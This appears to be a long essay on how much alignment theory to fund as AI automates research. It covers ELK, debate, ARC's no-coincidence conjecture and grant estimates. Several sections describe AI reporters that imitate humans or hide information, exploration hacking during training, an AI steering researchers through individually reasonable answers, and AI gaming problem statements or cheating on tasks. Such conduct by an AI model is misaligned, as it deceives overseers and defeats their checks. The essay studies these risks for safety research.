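*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) largely supplies all six. Its example is a version of Christiano's camera problem, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that people can't operate themselves. The AI picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A prediction model that correctly forecasts the faked video must have computed somewhere that the diamond would be gone. The problem is to train the model to report such facts.

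For the formal model, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. They also suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. People might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor has a variable for whatever occupies each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

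- A direct translator uses the predictor's variables to work out where the diamond is. If the diamond is gone, it answers that it is gone.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If the fake is convincing, it answers that the diamond is safe.

People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they are sure of. Both reporters give the same answers to those questions and get the same score, so the scores do not favour the honest one.

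Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to program. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are alive in large squares of the grid, and they think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator needs the exact cell pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules by which objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler program, and a training method that favours simplicity would produce it.

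The problem assumes that people make no mistakes in the training answers, that any AI assistants they use are honest, and that the questions concern plain facts people already understand. These assumptions make the problem easier, but others make it harder. The predictor's model of the world may be arbitrarily different from the human one, and the method can use only a little more computing power than ordinary training. If a method fails even with the helpful assumptions, people can safely discard it. But if an AI found one that worked, somebody would have to check that it still worked when people made mistakes.

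To meet the success criterion, the modified model must cost about as much to train as the original, run about as fast and do the same job about as well. It must also never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one. Cost, speed and performance are easy to measure, but Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They don't expect one until somebody solves the problem, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

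In practice, Christiano's search for counterexamples works as a game in which a "builder" proposes training methods and a "breaker" tries to defeat them. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a diamond because the AI will have installed a convincing fake. If the model then reports that the real diamond is still there, it has clearly failed.

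One can test whether the formal claim still captures the concern by thinking of other ways to produce reassuring footage. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the camera may point at a moving picture, the people on screen may be actors, or somebody may have replaced a person with a double. A useful reporter has to distinguish all of these from the ordinary explanation that the people are safe and well.

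### How to meet the criterion and miss the point

Many of the known false solutions come from a public contest, which the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced soon after the original report. To win, an entrant had to propose a method that handled every counterexample found so far. The methods that Christiano's group and the entrants tried show how a bad reporter can satisfy a rule without becoming honest:

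| Rule for training the reporter | How a bad reporter can satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is complicated enough, imitating a person is simpler than translating what the predictor knows |
| Penalise reporters that use late stages of the predictor's computation | A thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, so the predictor knows what people will believe before it knows the truth |
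| Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors | The reporter checks that it has the expected predictor and otherwise answers with nonsense |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides information for the other AI in its choice of words |
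| Penalise large changes in the answer after small changes in the predictor | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the truth |

ARC advised entrants to expect one very general attack, in which the model learns to do exactly what its training rewards. A proposal had to explain why this would not happen or why the method would still work if it did.

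According to *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the contest drew 197 proposals, and 32 of them won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a promising new idea, but nobody won that much. The winning methods handled the listed counterexamples, but ARC gave new counterexamples to the main types of method. It acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

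An AI could do very well under rules like these without making progress. The rules reward any method that forces the breaker to assume something new, so the AI could generate thousands of variations that each need a slightly different counterexample. ARC dealt with 197 proposals by sorting them into families, but it had human experts to decide which differences mattered.

The full criterion is harder to satisfy in this way, but it also has gaps. A method might pass because it is too convoluted for any breaker to analyse, or because it produces a model whose internal state is so tangled that nobody can say whether it "knew" the truth. In either case, the breaker has no unambiguous failure to point to.

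Even if an AI perfectly solved the problem as Christiano and colleagues state it, and so produced an honest reporter, part of the original concern would remain. They imagine a ten-second advert, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Their version of the problem doesn't require the reporter to reveal the manipulation, because the person would not understand how the advert worked. They hope to handle such cases separately, by comparing the person with possible versions of themselves who saw other adverts. If only one version wants paperclips, something has probably gone wrong. They call this approach a best guess that needs much more work.

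### A theorem about debate

UK AISI looks for precise problems by starting from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team breaks the overall claim into the smaller claims it depends on, and repeats this until it reaches a theorem to prove or an experiment to run.

One such theorem concerns a new form of debate, from work led by Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument too complex for an honest opponent to refute in a reasonable time. The theorem Pfau describes would show that the debaters are honest at every approximate equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing its strategy.

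This depends on an assumption about stability, roughly that small errors must not overturn the conclusion. A case built on a hundred pieces of evidence that each add a little support is stable, but a chain of a hundred steps that must all be right is not. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, debaters may begin by restating the question, and if they restate it wrongly, all the evidence that follows is useless. The team hopes to show that a weaker form of stability is enough to rule out deliberate mistakes, which worry it more than accidental ones.

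A proof would establish that the game rewards correct answers if the debaters play it well enough and the assumptions hold. In the team's sketch of a safety case, a developer would still have to show that:

- training really did teach the systems to play the game well;
- the systems will behave in much the same way after deployment;
- it is safe enough for them to be right most of the time.

The claim about training is especially hard to defend. A system might deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Pfau points out that existing proofs that training will find the best solution usually apply to much simpler problems than training a large neural network.

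The theorem concerns correct answers, but UK AISI wants honest systems and lists a formal definition of honesty among its open problems. An honest system can be wrong, so a definition might make the task easier by letting researchers ask for less than a correct answer every time.

Correct answers can also mislead when taken together. Pfau imagines an AI that advises on research for a long time. Each answer is reasonable, but together they steer people away from a direction the AI knows would be useful. A judge who looks at one answer at a time would find nothing wrong. The team has been trying to define another game, in which an AI would choose almost at random among equally good answers and so have little room to steer. An AI that proved the debate theorem would not have solved this problem, and might even steer people through how it chose to present the proof.

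### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts with the concern that people may be unable to explain what neural networks do. A trained network performs far better than a random one, and ARC believes that something in the trained network's structure must explain this. It wants explanations that a computer could use to estimate the risk of rare failures, even if no person could understand the explanations. Researchers disagree about whether such structure must exist, and ARC found this vague claim hard to argue about, so it looked for a precise one.

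ARC borrowed the idea from Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up 10% of the digits of π. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would look for an explanation.

The formal version is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit on strings of 3*n* bits, ARC's outrageous coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

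If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that does too. A random circuit should therefore produce about a thousand such outputs. The chance that it produces none is roughly:

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(4ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

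The conjecture is that there is a checking program that takes a circuit and a hint, where the running time and the length of the hint grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept it, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

ARC discarded two earlier versions of the conjecture. The first was about circuits that output a single bit, which is always 1. Many random circuits of some natural kinds do this, so it is hardly a coincidence. The checking program could also satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if it always got a 1. The second version, about circuits with several output bits, ruled out this trick but did not fix the first problem. ARC says that someone may find a trick that makes the current version trivial too, in which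 case it would want to revise the statement.

A proof of the conjecture would show that all these circuits have short hints that a computer can check, but the hints might not describe the circuits' structure in any natural sense. ARC thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. For example, the conjecture would follow immediately if every circuit with the property had a short ordinary proof that it does. Complexity theorists generally doubt that such proofs always exist, and ARC hopes for a weaker kind of evidence that would work even without them.

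ARC suspects that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. An AI told to prove it might therefore never finish, even if the conjecture is true. ARC would be glad to have a particular checking program that probably works, but people would need another way to judge it, because the AI could not offer a proof.

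Several steps would remain between such a program and safer AI, including getting from circuits to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose certain very wide random networks as a setting for the conjecture. They show that these networks' outputs are nearly independent if the function each artificial neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. This gives a baseline against which a coincidence would stand out. But developers would need explanations of trained networks, which are far from random.

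The conjecture is only that the hints exist, so someone would also have to find them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be written so that reading its code doesn't reveal how it works. If the same could be true of a network, studying it after training might be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record new structure as it appears.

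The explanations would then have to help with safety. Many ARC researchers still hope to use them to notice when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC is mostly working on other things for now. ARC has also spent little time recently on what an AI should be aligned to, which the overview describes as the most neglected part of the programme.

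Refuting the conjecture could also be useful, because ARC says it might then lose faith in its approach and look for another. But people would have to check that the refutation was about explanations rather than a mistake in the conjecture's statement. As an example of such a mistake, Jacob Hilton of ARC says that if random circuits turned out not to behave as ARC expects, the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

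A funder would therefore learn different things from progress on the two problems. A proof of the debate theorem would fill one gap in a safety argument whose other gaps UK AISI has already listed. A good answer to the no-coincidence conjecture would mainly show whether ARC's research programme is worth continuing. Both problems are precise enough for outsiders to work on without first accepting the wider plan. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, for example, proves that with one extra assumption the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself.

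### Whether people have to formulate the problems

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that formulating problems has become the main bottleneck in alignment research. AI is rapidly taking over work with clear instructions, such as running a specified experiment or proving a lemma when the strategy is clear. It is much less able to decide what "deceptive alignment" should mean in a test, or what a mathematical definition of a model's persona should capture. Africa counts three of five research agendas whose researchers explicitly say they have not found the right precise questions. UK AISI also says that many of the open problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on.

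Africa expects AI to make this work about twice as productive, and expects no dramatic change within 18 months of March 2026. For example, an AI might propose twenty definitions, but a person would have to decide which one captured the concern. Part of the reason is that a bad definition is harder to notice than a bad experiment.

The evidence for this forecast is weak. Africa calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!" and asks readers for any good benchmark of AI's ability to formulate problems. The forecast therefore relies mostly on the impressions of researchers, who may overrate the part of the job they expect to keep. AI systems have also solved many more open mathematical problems since March, so a forecast from that month may be out of date.

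Africa also describes how the opposite view could turn out to be right. What people call research taste might be ordinary reasoning and search, in which case an AI could acquire it suddenly as its reasoning improved. Better tools for checking alignment claims would also help. If a tool could quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions that people could test, an AI would learn which of its definitions were bad, much as it learns from failed proofs.

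ARC's discarded conjectures suggest that AI could already do part of this work. Finding the random-input trick meant looking for a simple program that satisfied the statement, and current systems are good at that kind of search. But an AI could easily have reported the program as a solution, because recognising it as a cheat required knowing what ARC wanted an explanation to do.

Some of this judgement may become more mechanical. Hilton describes how ARC hopes to decide, without relying on mathematical taste, which coincidences need an explanation. About a thousand statements can be specified in ten bits. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and these need no deeper explanation. An AI could apply this rule as well as a person could, but someone had to think of it and decide that it captured what mathematicians mean by a coincidence.

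Theorists could test how well an AI repairs faulty problem statements, in addition to asking it to make vague questions precise. They could give it unpublished drafts, some sound and some with a known flaw, then check whether it finds the flaws and whether its corrected versions still capture the concern behind each draft.

### The risk of fixing the wrong target

Even if people are better than AI at writing success criteria, they may write them too early. A rough agenda leaves an AI some freedom to notice that the question is wrong, but an AI given a precise criterion may try to satisfy it and neglect everything the criterion leaves out. Nesov's argument for handing over unfinished work therefore doesn't necessarily apply to precise criteria.

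A commenter on UK AISI's agenda made a related objection. Researchers can formalise a small idea before they use it, but some ideas grow until they are as large as the whole alignment problem. The commenter's example was systematic human error, because almost every error would look systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. For ideas like this, the commenter wanted researchers to study how AI systems could safely develop a concept step by step, or how people could extract it from what another system has already learned.

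The team replied with a narrower problem, in which people answer a small share of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. The team wants the outcome of a debate to be "uncertain" whenever that many errors could reverse the result. For example, the result might depend on a majority of 100 equally important answers, up to five of which may be wrong. If 70 support the conclusion, it stands whichever five are wrong, but if only 52 support it, the outcome should be "uncertain".

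This doesn't need a complete theory of human error, which seems a good reason to prefer it, but it still needs a believable limit on how many answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that a debater can sway people through its style, which might push the number of wrong answers past that limit.

Christiano and colleagues share some of the commenter's doubts. They think many questions in alignment theory will probably turn out to be subtly mis-posed or unhelpful. They suggest starting with a specific case, such as the diamond, because it is hard to know what a solution should do until someone needs one. On this view, an early criterion mainly helps people find out what is wrong with the question, which works only if they can change the criterion as they learn from it.

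*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025, which is to predict a neural network's behavior better than one could by running the network on random inputs. Random tests can easily miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in a billion cases, and ARC hopes to estimate the chance of such failures from the network's structure. ARC calls its new principle only a "semi-formalization" of the belief behind its research.

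The new goal has already led to a method that beats random testing on simple random networks. The goal also divides well into separate problems, because different people can work on different kinds of network, and this should suit AI researchers too. But the principle requires a "mechanistic" estimate, and the Alignment Research Center has no clear definition of that word. It usually explains the word as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It then gives examples of ways to break this rule, such as building a very complicated object from the network and testing it on a hundred random inputs.

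An AI told only to beat random testing might find a disguised version of random testing that is not among the known examples. That method's estimates could be excellent on average and still miss the rare failures that ARC cares about. A list of forbidden tricks would let people reject the tricks they already knew, but to recognise a new one they would need to understand why the others were forbidden.

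Cheap AI labour could increase or reduce this risk. Thousands of copies could pursue a bad target before anyone objected, as Segerie feared with bad agendas. But some copies could look for trivial solutions to the problem statement before the rest began work, and could find in a day a loophole that might take a human theorist months to notice. This would help most with statements like ARC's original conjecture, where the trick is easy to recognise once found. It would help less when the statement is sound mathematics but describes the wrong kind of AI system.

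People also need to decide when to give up on a target. ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use a network's structure to improve its estimates. It says finding good examples in simple models would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". Problem statements for AI researchers could include a similar warning sign and a date by which people would check for it. Otherwise, the AI researchers could keep producing correct results long after the question had stopped being useful.

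## How much theory to fund now, and which kinds

Writing good problem statements takes theorists' time, and a funder has to decide how much of that time to pay for before AI systems can do more of the work. No calculation can settle this, because nobody has measured the quantities involved, but a rough one helps identify which disagreements would change the decision.

### A rough estimate

Suppose again that the chance of a hard world is 0.3 and that r_hard, the chance that AI research succeeds there, is 0.23. Theory funded now can help in two ways. As preparation, it raises r_hard by some amount *d*, because AI researchers start from better questions and people have better tests for the answers. As a hedge, it gives people a chance *t* of finishing a theory and getting developers to use it in cases where AI research fails anyway. (This *d* is unrelated to the discount in the earlier rule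 about waiting.) The overall chance of success then rises by:

0.3 × [*d* + (1 − r_hard − *d*) × *t*]

If *d* is 0.05 and *t* is 0.02, the rise is 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.72 × 0.02), or about 0.019. Preparation contributes 0.015 of this and the hedge only about 0.004.

Some of that preparation might have happened without the grant. AI systems may learn to find good definitions, or discover in a week the obstacles that took a theorist two years to find. If later AI labour would have supplied four fifths of *d* in time, the grant adds only 0.01 to r_hard, and the total rise drops to about 0.007, with the hedge contributing slightly more than the preparation.

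All these inputs are illustrative, and a funder should replace them with their own. The share that AI would have supplied anyway is probably the easiest to investigate, by testing whether AI systems can formulate the questions behind theorists' unpublished work. If an AI formulated four out of five as well as the theorists did, 0.007 would be a better guide than 0.019.

### Where the three positions disagree

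People who would leave theory to AI expect AI systems to formulate most problems themselves, so they think a grant adds little to r_hard. They also start with a higher estimate of r_hard. Supporters of a hedge think r_hard is close to zero and that better questions won't raise it much, so for them nearly everything depends on *t*. Those who favour preparation expect a large *d* and can accept a very small *t*. The table shows inputs that supporters of each position might choose, with the chance of a hard world still at 0.3.

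| Position | r_hard | *d*, after subtracting what AI would supply | *t* | Rise from preparation | Rise from hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Leave theory to AI | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Fund as a hedge | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Fund as preparation | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

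The case for a hedge requires a surprisingly high *t*. The earlier example of a large programme implies a *t* of less than 0.007, which lowers the total in the hedge row from 0.017 to about 0.005. Someone who shares MIRI's view would put both r_hard and *t* near zero. The total would then be near zero too, and spending on policy would make more sense.

Every total is proportional to the chance of a hard world, so a funder who put that chance at 0.6 and left the other inputs alone would get totals twice as high. That is a reason to spend more on theory relative to other things, but it doesn't help in choosing between preparation and a hedge.

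### What the same money could do elsewhere

A rise of 0.019 is worth funding only if the money could not do more elsewhere. For scale, the largest relevant grant went to Resolution, the nonprofit that launched as Sequent. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is Resolution's only funder for now.

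If $160 million of theory produced the whole rise of 0.019, each percentage point would cost about $83 million. If the rise were 0.007, each point would cost about $220 million. Neither figure is an estimate of what Resolution's grant will achieve, because Resolution also plans experiments and substantial engineering.

Experimental work is the most obvious alternative. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced more than $30 million in funding (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). The same $160 million would pay for about five programmes of that size. Each would have to raise the chance of success by about 0.36 percentage points to match a total rise of 0.019, or by about 0.14 to match 0.007. FAR.AI hopes for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but nobody knows how to convert those into percentage points.

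The comparison also depends on which worlds the alternative to theory helps in. Suppose experiments would raise AI research's chance of success by one percentage point in both hard and easy worlds. That gain of 0.01 falls between the two figures for theory, 0.007 and 0.019. But seven tenths of it would come in easy worlds, where failure does less harm. A funder who counts only hard worlds would value the experiments at 0.003, which is less than either figure for theory.

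Money spent on slowing AI development could help theory as well as compete with it, since more time raises *t*. Suppose a policy campaign made a long slowdown five percentage points more likely, and that the slowdown raised the chance of success in a hard world by 30 points. The campaign would be worth 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.0045. This is below either figure for theory, but the campaign would be the better buy if it cost a tenth as much as theory.

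These comparisons evaluate a whole programme, while most funders are deciding about the next million. The best available theorists tend to be funded first, so later money goes to people who would otherwise not have made the cut. Resolution admits that a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams already limits how much money the field can use, and that its own recruitment may make this worse. Its grant therefore leaves other funders less to do for established theorists. They can still do plenty for younger ones, because Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. It suggests that the field create positions like postdoctoral fellowships for them.

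### Which work becomes cheaper if a funder waits

Some kinds of theoretical work merit more funding than others. Africa divides alignment research into four categories by how soon AI can take it over. The timing depends on how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on.

| Category | Example from alignment theory | Forecast in March 2026 |
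|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Nearly full automation of most alignment tasks in 6 to 12 months, with mathematics perhaps 6 to 12 months behind |
| Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of a debate protocol under different assumptions | Continued rapid progress, without a date |
| Formalisation | Defining what it means for one model to align the next | About a twofold gain, with no dramatic change for 18 months |
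| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a line of research deserves more effort | Probably the last to go |

The earlier rule about waiting leads to very different conclusions for these categories, again assuming that a later result is worth half as much. If execution becomes a hundred times cheaper, waiting is better unless AI researchers are very unlikely to do reliable work in time. Waiting is never better for formalisation if it becomes only twice as cheap, even if AI researchers are certain to succeed. A funder who accepts Africa's forecast should therefore pay for formalisation now and leave routine proofs for later.

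Africa similarly advises grant-makers to fund open-ended technical work and formalisation, and to stop funding people whose main job is to carry out specified tasks. He says his own team should concentrate on formalisation and strategic judgement, and build tools to take over specified execution. He expects senior researchers with good judgement to become more valuable as execution gets cheaper, because each can direct more work, but he is less confident that organisations should hire large numbers of them.

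A funder can't easily buy strategic judgement on its own, because the people who have it usually do other research too. How much judgement is needed also depends on what kind of argument would show that an advanced system is safe. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks several independent lines of evidence could make such an argument reasonably easy to verify. If so, the job would mostly be to collect good evidence, and judgement would matter less. But it would matter a great deal if the evidence shared hidden assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers, because somebody would have to notice them.

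### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2026, the forecast about execution looked roughly right. The agents that Kirgis, Chen and their colleagues tested did nearly all the technical work once people had set up the task, though that task falls outside this category.

The expected delay in mathematics has not appeared, at least for proving theorems. Africa inferred it from benchmarks on which well-defined mathematics was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. He also relied on a colleague's argument that theoretical computer science would be slower because it is hard to check whether an abstraction leaves out something important. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark. Much of this went beyond routine lemmas, because solving an open problem requires a model to find its own strategy. The colleague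 may still be right about alignment, where the abstraction is the difficult part, but AI has managed to prove hard theorems that somebody had already stated.

AI has therefore advanced faster than the March forecast suggested on open-ended work where a computer can check the answer, but it still struggles where researchers have to judge whether they are making progress, as the two rejected papers showed. Africa's example of slow progress is Google DeepMind's research on debate, which had strong teams and automation but kept running into unexpected problems, such as panels of AI judges whose mistakes were too similar.

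His forecasts about task length are harder to score. He expected that, if the recent trend continued, models would complete tasks of about two days by October 2026 and four to five days by April 2027. METR's June estimates for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Two days is well within that range, so the estimates can't confirm or refute the forecast.

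The 18 months he allowed for formalisation end in September 2027. Nobody has published a good test of that skill, so a sudden improvement could already have happened without anyone measuring it. He also recommends testing new models on formalisation and proposing research directions, which would cost far less than a wrong guess about when to stop funding people.

These results support a narrower version of his advice. In March, it was sensible to fund a proposal to prove a precisely stated theorem about debate, but now a funder should first spend a few hundred dollars having an AI try to prove it. It is still worth paying a theorist to work out which assumptions about judges are realistic, and what the theorem should say where they fail. Many projects include both kinds of work, and applicants could budget for AI to attempt the proofs.

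### What funders are doing

The main public programme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants in 2026, put the total at £27 million. The programme had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and several companies that develop or host AI models, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million.

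UK AISI gives no figure for theory's share of its funding. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the programme's research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Theory has a prominent place in the list, but the list doesn't show how the money was divided.

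Only one of the three projects that UK AISI chose as illustrations is mainly theoretical. In it, economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. In the second, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of solution training will find. In the third, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

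Even if half of the £27 million went to theory, theory would get about $18 million, roughly a ninth of Resolution's grant. The individual grants are also small, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging about £450,000. In Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR announces four projects under the same programme, funded at $165,000 each for one year. The projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

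For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. It later funded work on AI safety and complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin. In 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it made a single grant to Resolution of thirteen times the 2024 estimate. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant ever.

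Although funding has risen, there may be a gap in it. In March 2026, UK AISI still expected the Alignment Project to reopen for applications that summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had meanwhile left to lead Resolution, and other members of the alignment team went with him. *Reflections on AISI* says he left for family reasons.

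A new funder could start with the applicants UK AISI turned down. UK AISI invited 101 teams to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. Funding the other 41 would cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Some surely deserved to be rejected, and some have probably found money elsewhere, but experts have already reviewed them. The funder would also have to check which proposals AI progress has overtaken. UK AISI planned to break alignment into well-defined problems that outside specialists could solve in parallel, without understanding the whole. That is an efficient way to recruit mathematicians, but problems of this kind are also the first that AI systems can take over.

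### Whether automation has changed funders' minds

No funder appears to have publicly cited research by future AI as a reason to cut theory. OpenAI has given a reason to support theory that sounds much like a hedge, even though it is building an automated researcher. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants outside research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It thinks foundational and conceptual work by independent groups would be especially important then, because that work would be less likely to share the developers' mistakes. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution is modest for a company of its size, and it went to experimental projects as well as theory.

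UK AISI takes the middle view that automation may work for some parts of alignment and fail on others, and it has invited research to find out which. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board, give reasons for wanting provable guarantees that don't depend on who does the proving. Lincoln argues that a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure, meaning a strong search for anything that scores well, including ways around the solution.

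Resolution goes further and treats automation as a reason to spend more on theory. Its founders argue that theory helps people decide which directions of automated research are promising. Theory, like experiments, is a filter against false progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but offer no evidence for the ratio.

A made-up example shows why a second filter could be valuable. Suppose AI researchers propose 100 ideas, of which five are good. An experiment passes all five, along with 20% of the 95 bad ones, so about 21% of the ideas that pass are good. If a theoretical test then passes every good idea and 20% of the remaining bad ones, that share rises to about 57%. But the second filter adds nothing if it passes the same bad ideas as the first, for instance because both rely on the same assumptions about how models behave.

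Resolution is an organisation of theorists seeking funding, so its argument is a convenient one for it to make. But its founders are frank about the risks. They are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AIs don't scheme, and they say that any of their research bets could fail. They expect experiments to be needed even after a formal proof, because their theories will describe simplified systems. They also plan to look for obstacles, and they chose to stay independent of the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if obstacles were all they found.

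Their case for one large organisation is stronger than their case for the ratio. They think powerful AI may be only a few years away, and groups that exchange ideas every six months would manage six exchanges in three years, while people in the same building can talk daily. A large organisation can also afford the security that a developer may demand before sharing its best models. But a mistaken assumption could spread through one organisation faster than through sixty separate projects. Resolution's plans to give its research directors a lot of independence and pass some of its grant on to other groups should reduce that risk. A second funder could reduce it more by backing people who disagree with Resolution.

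### If automation arrives in one year, five or twenty

Both *d* and *t* depend on how long theorists have before AI takes over most alignment research, including formalisation. The next table compares funding theory now with saving the money to fund theory later. The inputs are again invented, with the chance of a hard world set at 0.3 and r_hard at 0.23.

| Automation arrives in | *d* | *t* | Rise from funding now |
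|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 20 years | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

With one year left, people have almost no chance of finishing a theory, so the hedge is worth almost nothing. Preparation is still possible, but mostly by people who already understand a problem, because a newcomer would spend most of the year learning the field. A funder could pay those who understand one for a few months to write down success criteria and known false solutions, and to set aside unpublished results as tests for AI researchers. The rise is about a sixth of the five-year figure, a smaller drop than the factor of ten Segerie guessed.

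The case for paying theorists now is strongest if AI systems that can do alignment research are about five years away. Specialists from neighbouring fields would have time to learn about alignment, propose something and see it fail at least once, and the AI systems would arrive soon enough to use what they learned. Large organisations also make sense on this schedule. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, which would leave it about three years at full size. However, in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Resolution's chief scientist says that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If it does, Resolution will reach full size at about the time it needs to have answers.

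If AI won't automate alignment research for twenty years, theory matters more, because people would have to do most of it themselves and would have time to do it. But funding it is less urgent, since a funder who waits three years still leaves theorists seventeen and will know more about which systems need aligning. The early years are better spent on training students and on questions that have to be answered in sequence. Worst-case theory has an advantage over research on the quirks of current language models, because a method that works whatever a network learns is more likely to keep working after developers change how they build AI.

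Few people know which case they are in. Suppose a funder gives the three cases chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. The expected rise is about 0.012, and the five-year case accounts for about 80% of it. If the one-year case instead has a 70% chance and the five-year case only 20%, the five-year case still accounts for more than half. A funder can therefore think that AI will probably take over alignment research very soon and still choose grants mainly for the possibility that it won't.

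Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about all work to prevent an AI takeover. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It argues that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earlier dates, when there is more risk to reduce and fewer people are working on it. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two.

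Part of the argument is about how much good it would do to avoid a takeover. The note's two authors each estimated how good the future would be if people avoided one, and their figures for 2035 were 29% and 54% higher than for 2027. They expect a slower transition to leave more time to deal with other dangers, such as a small group seizing power. Work on the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce risk by correspondingly more to do as much good. The authors call these rough guesses and say estimates made on another day could easily have come out the other way.

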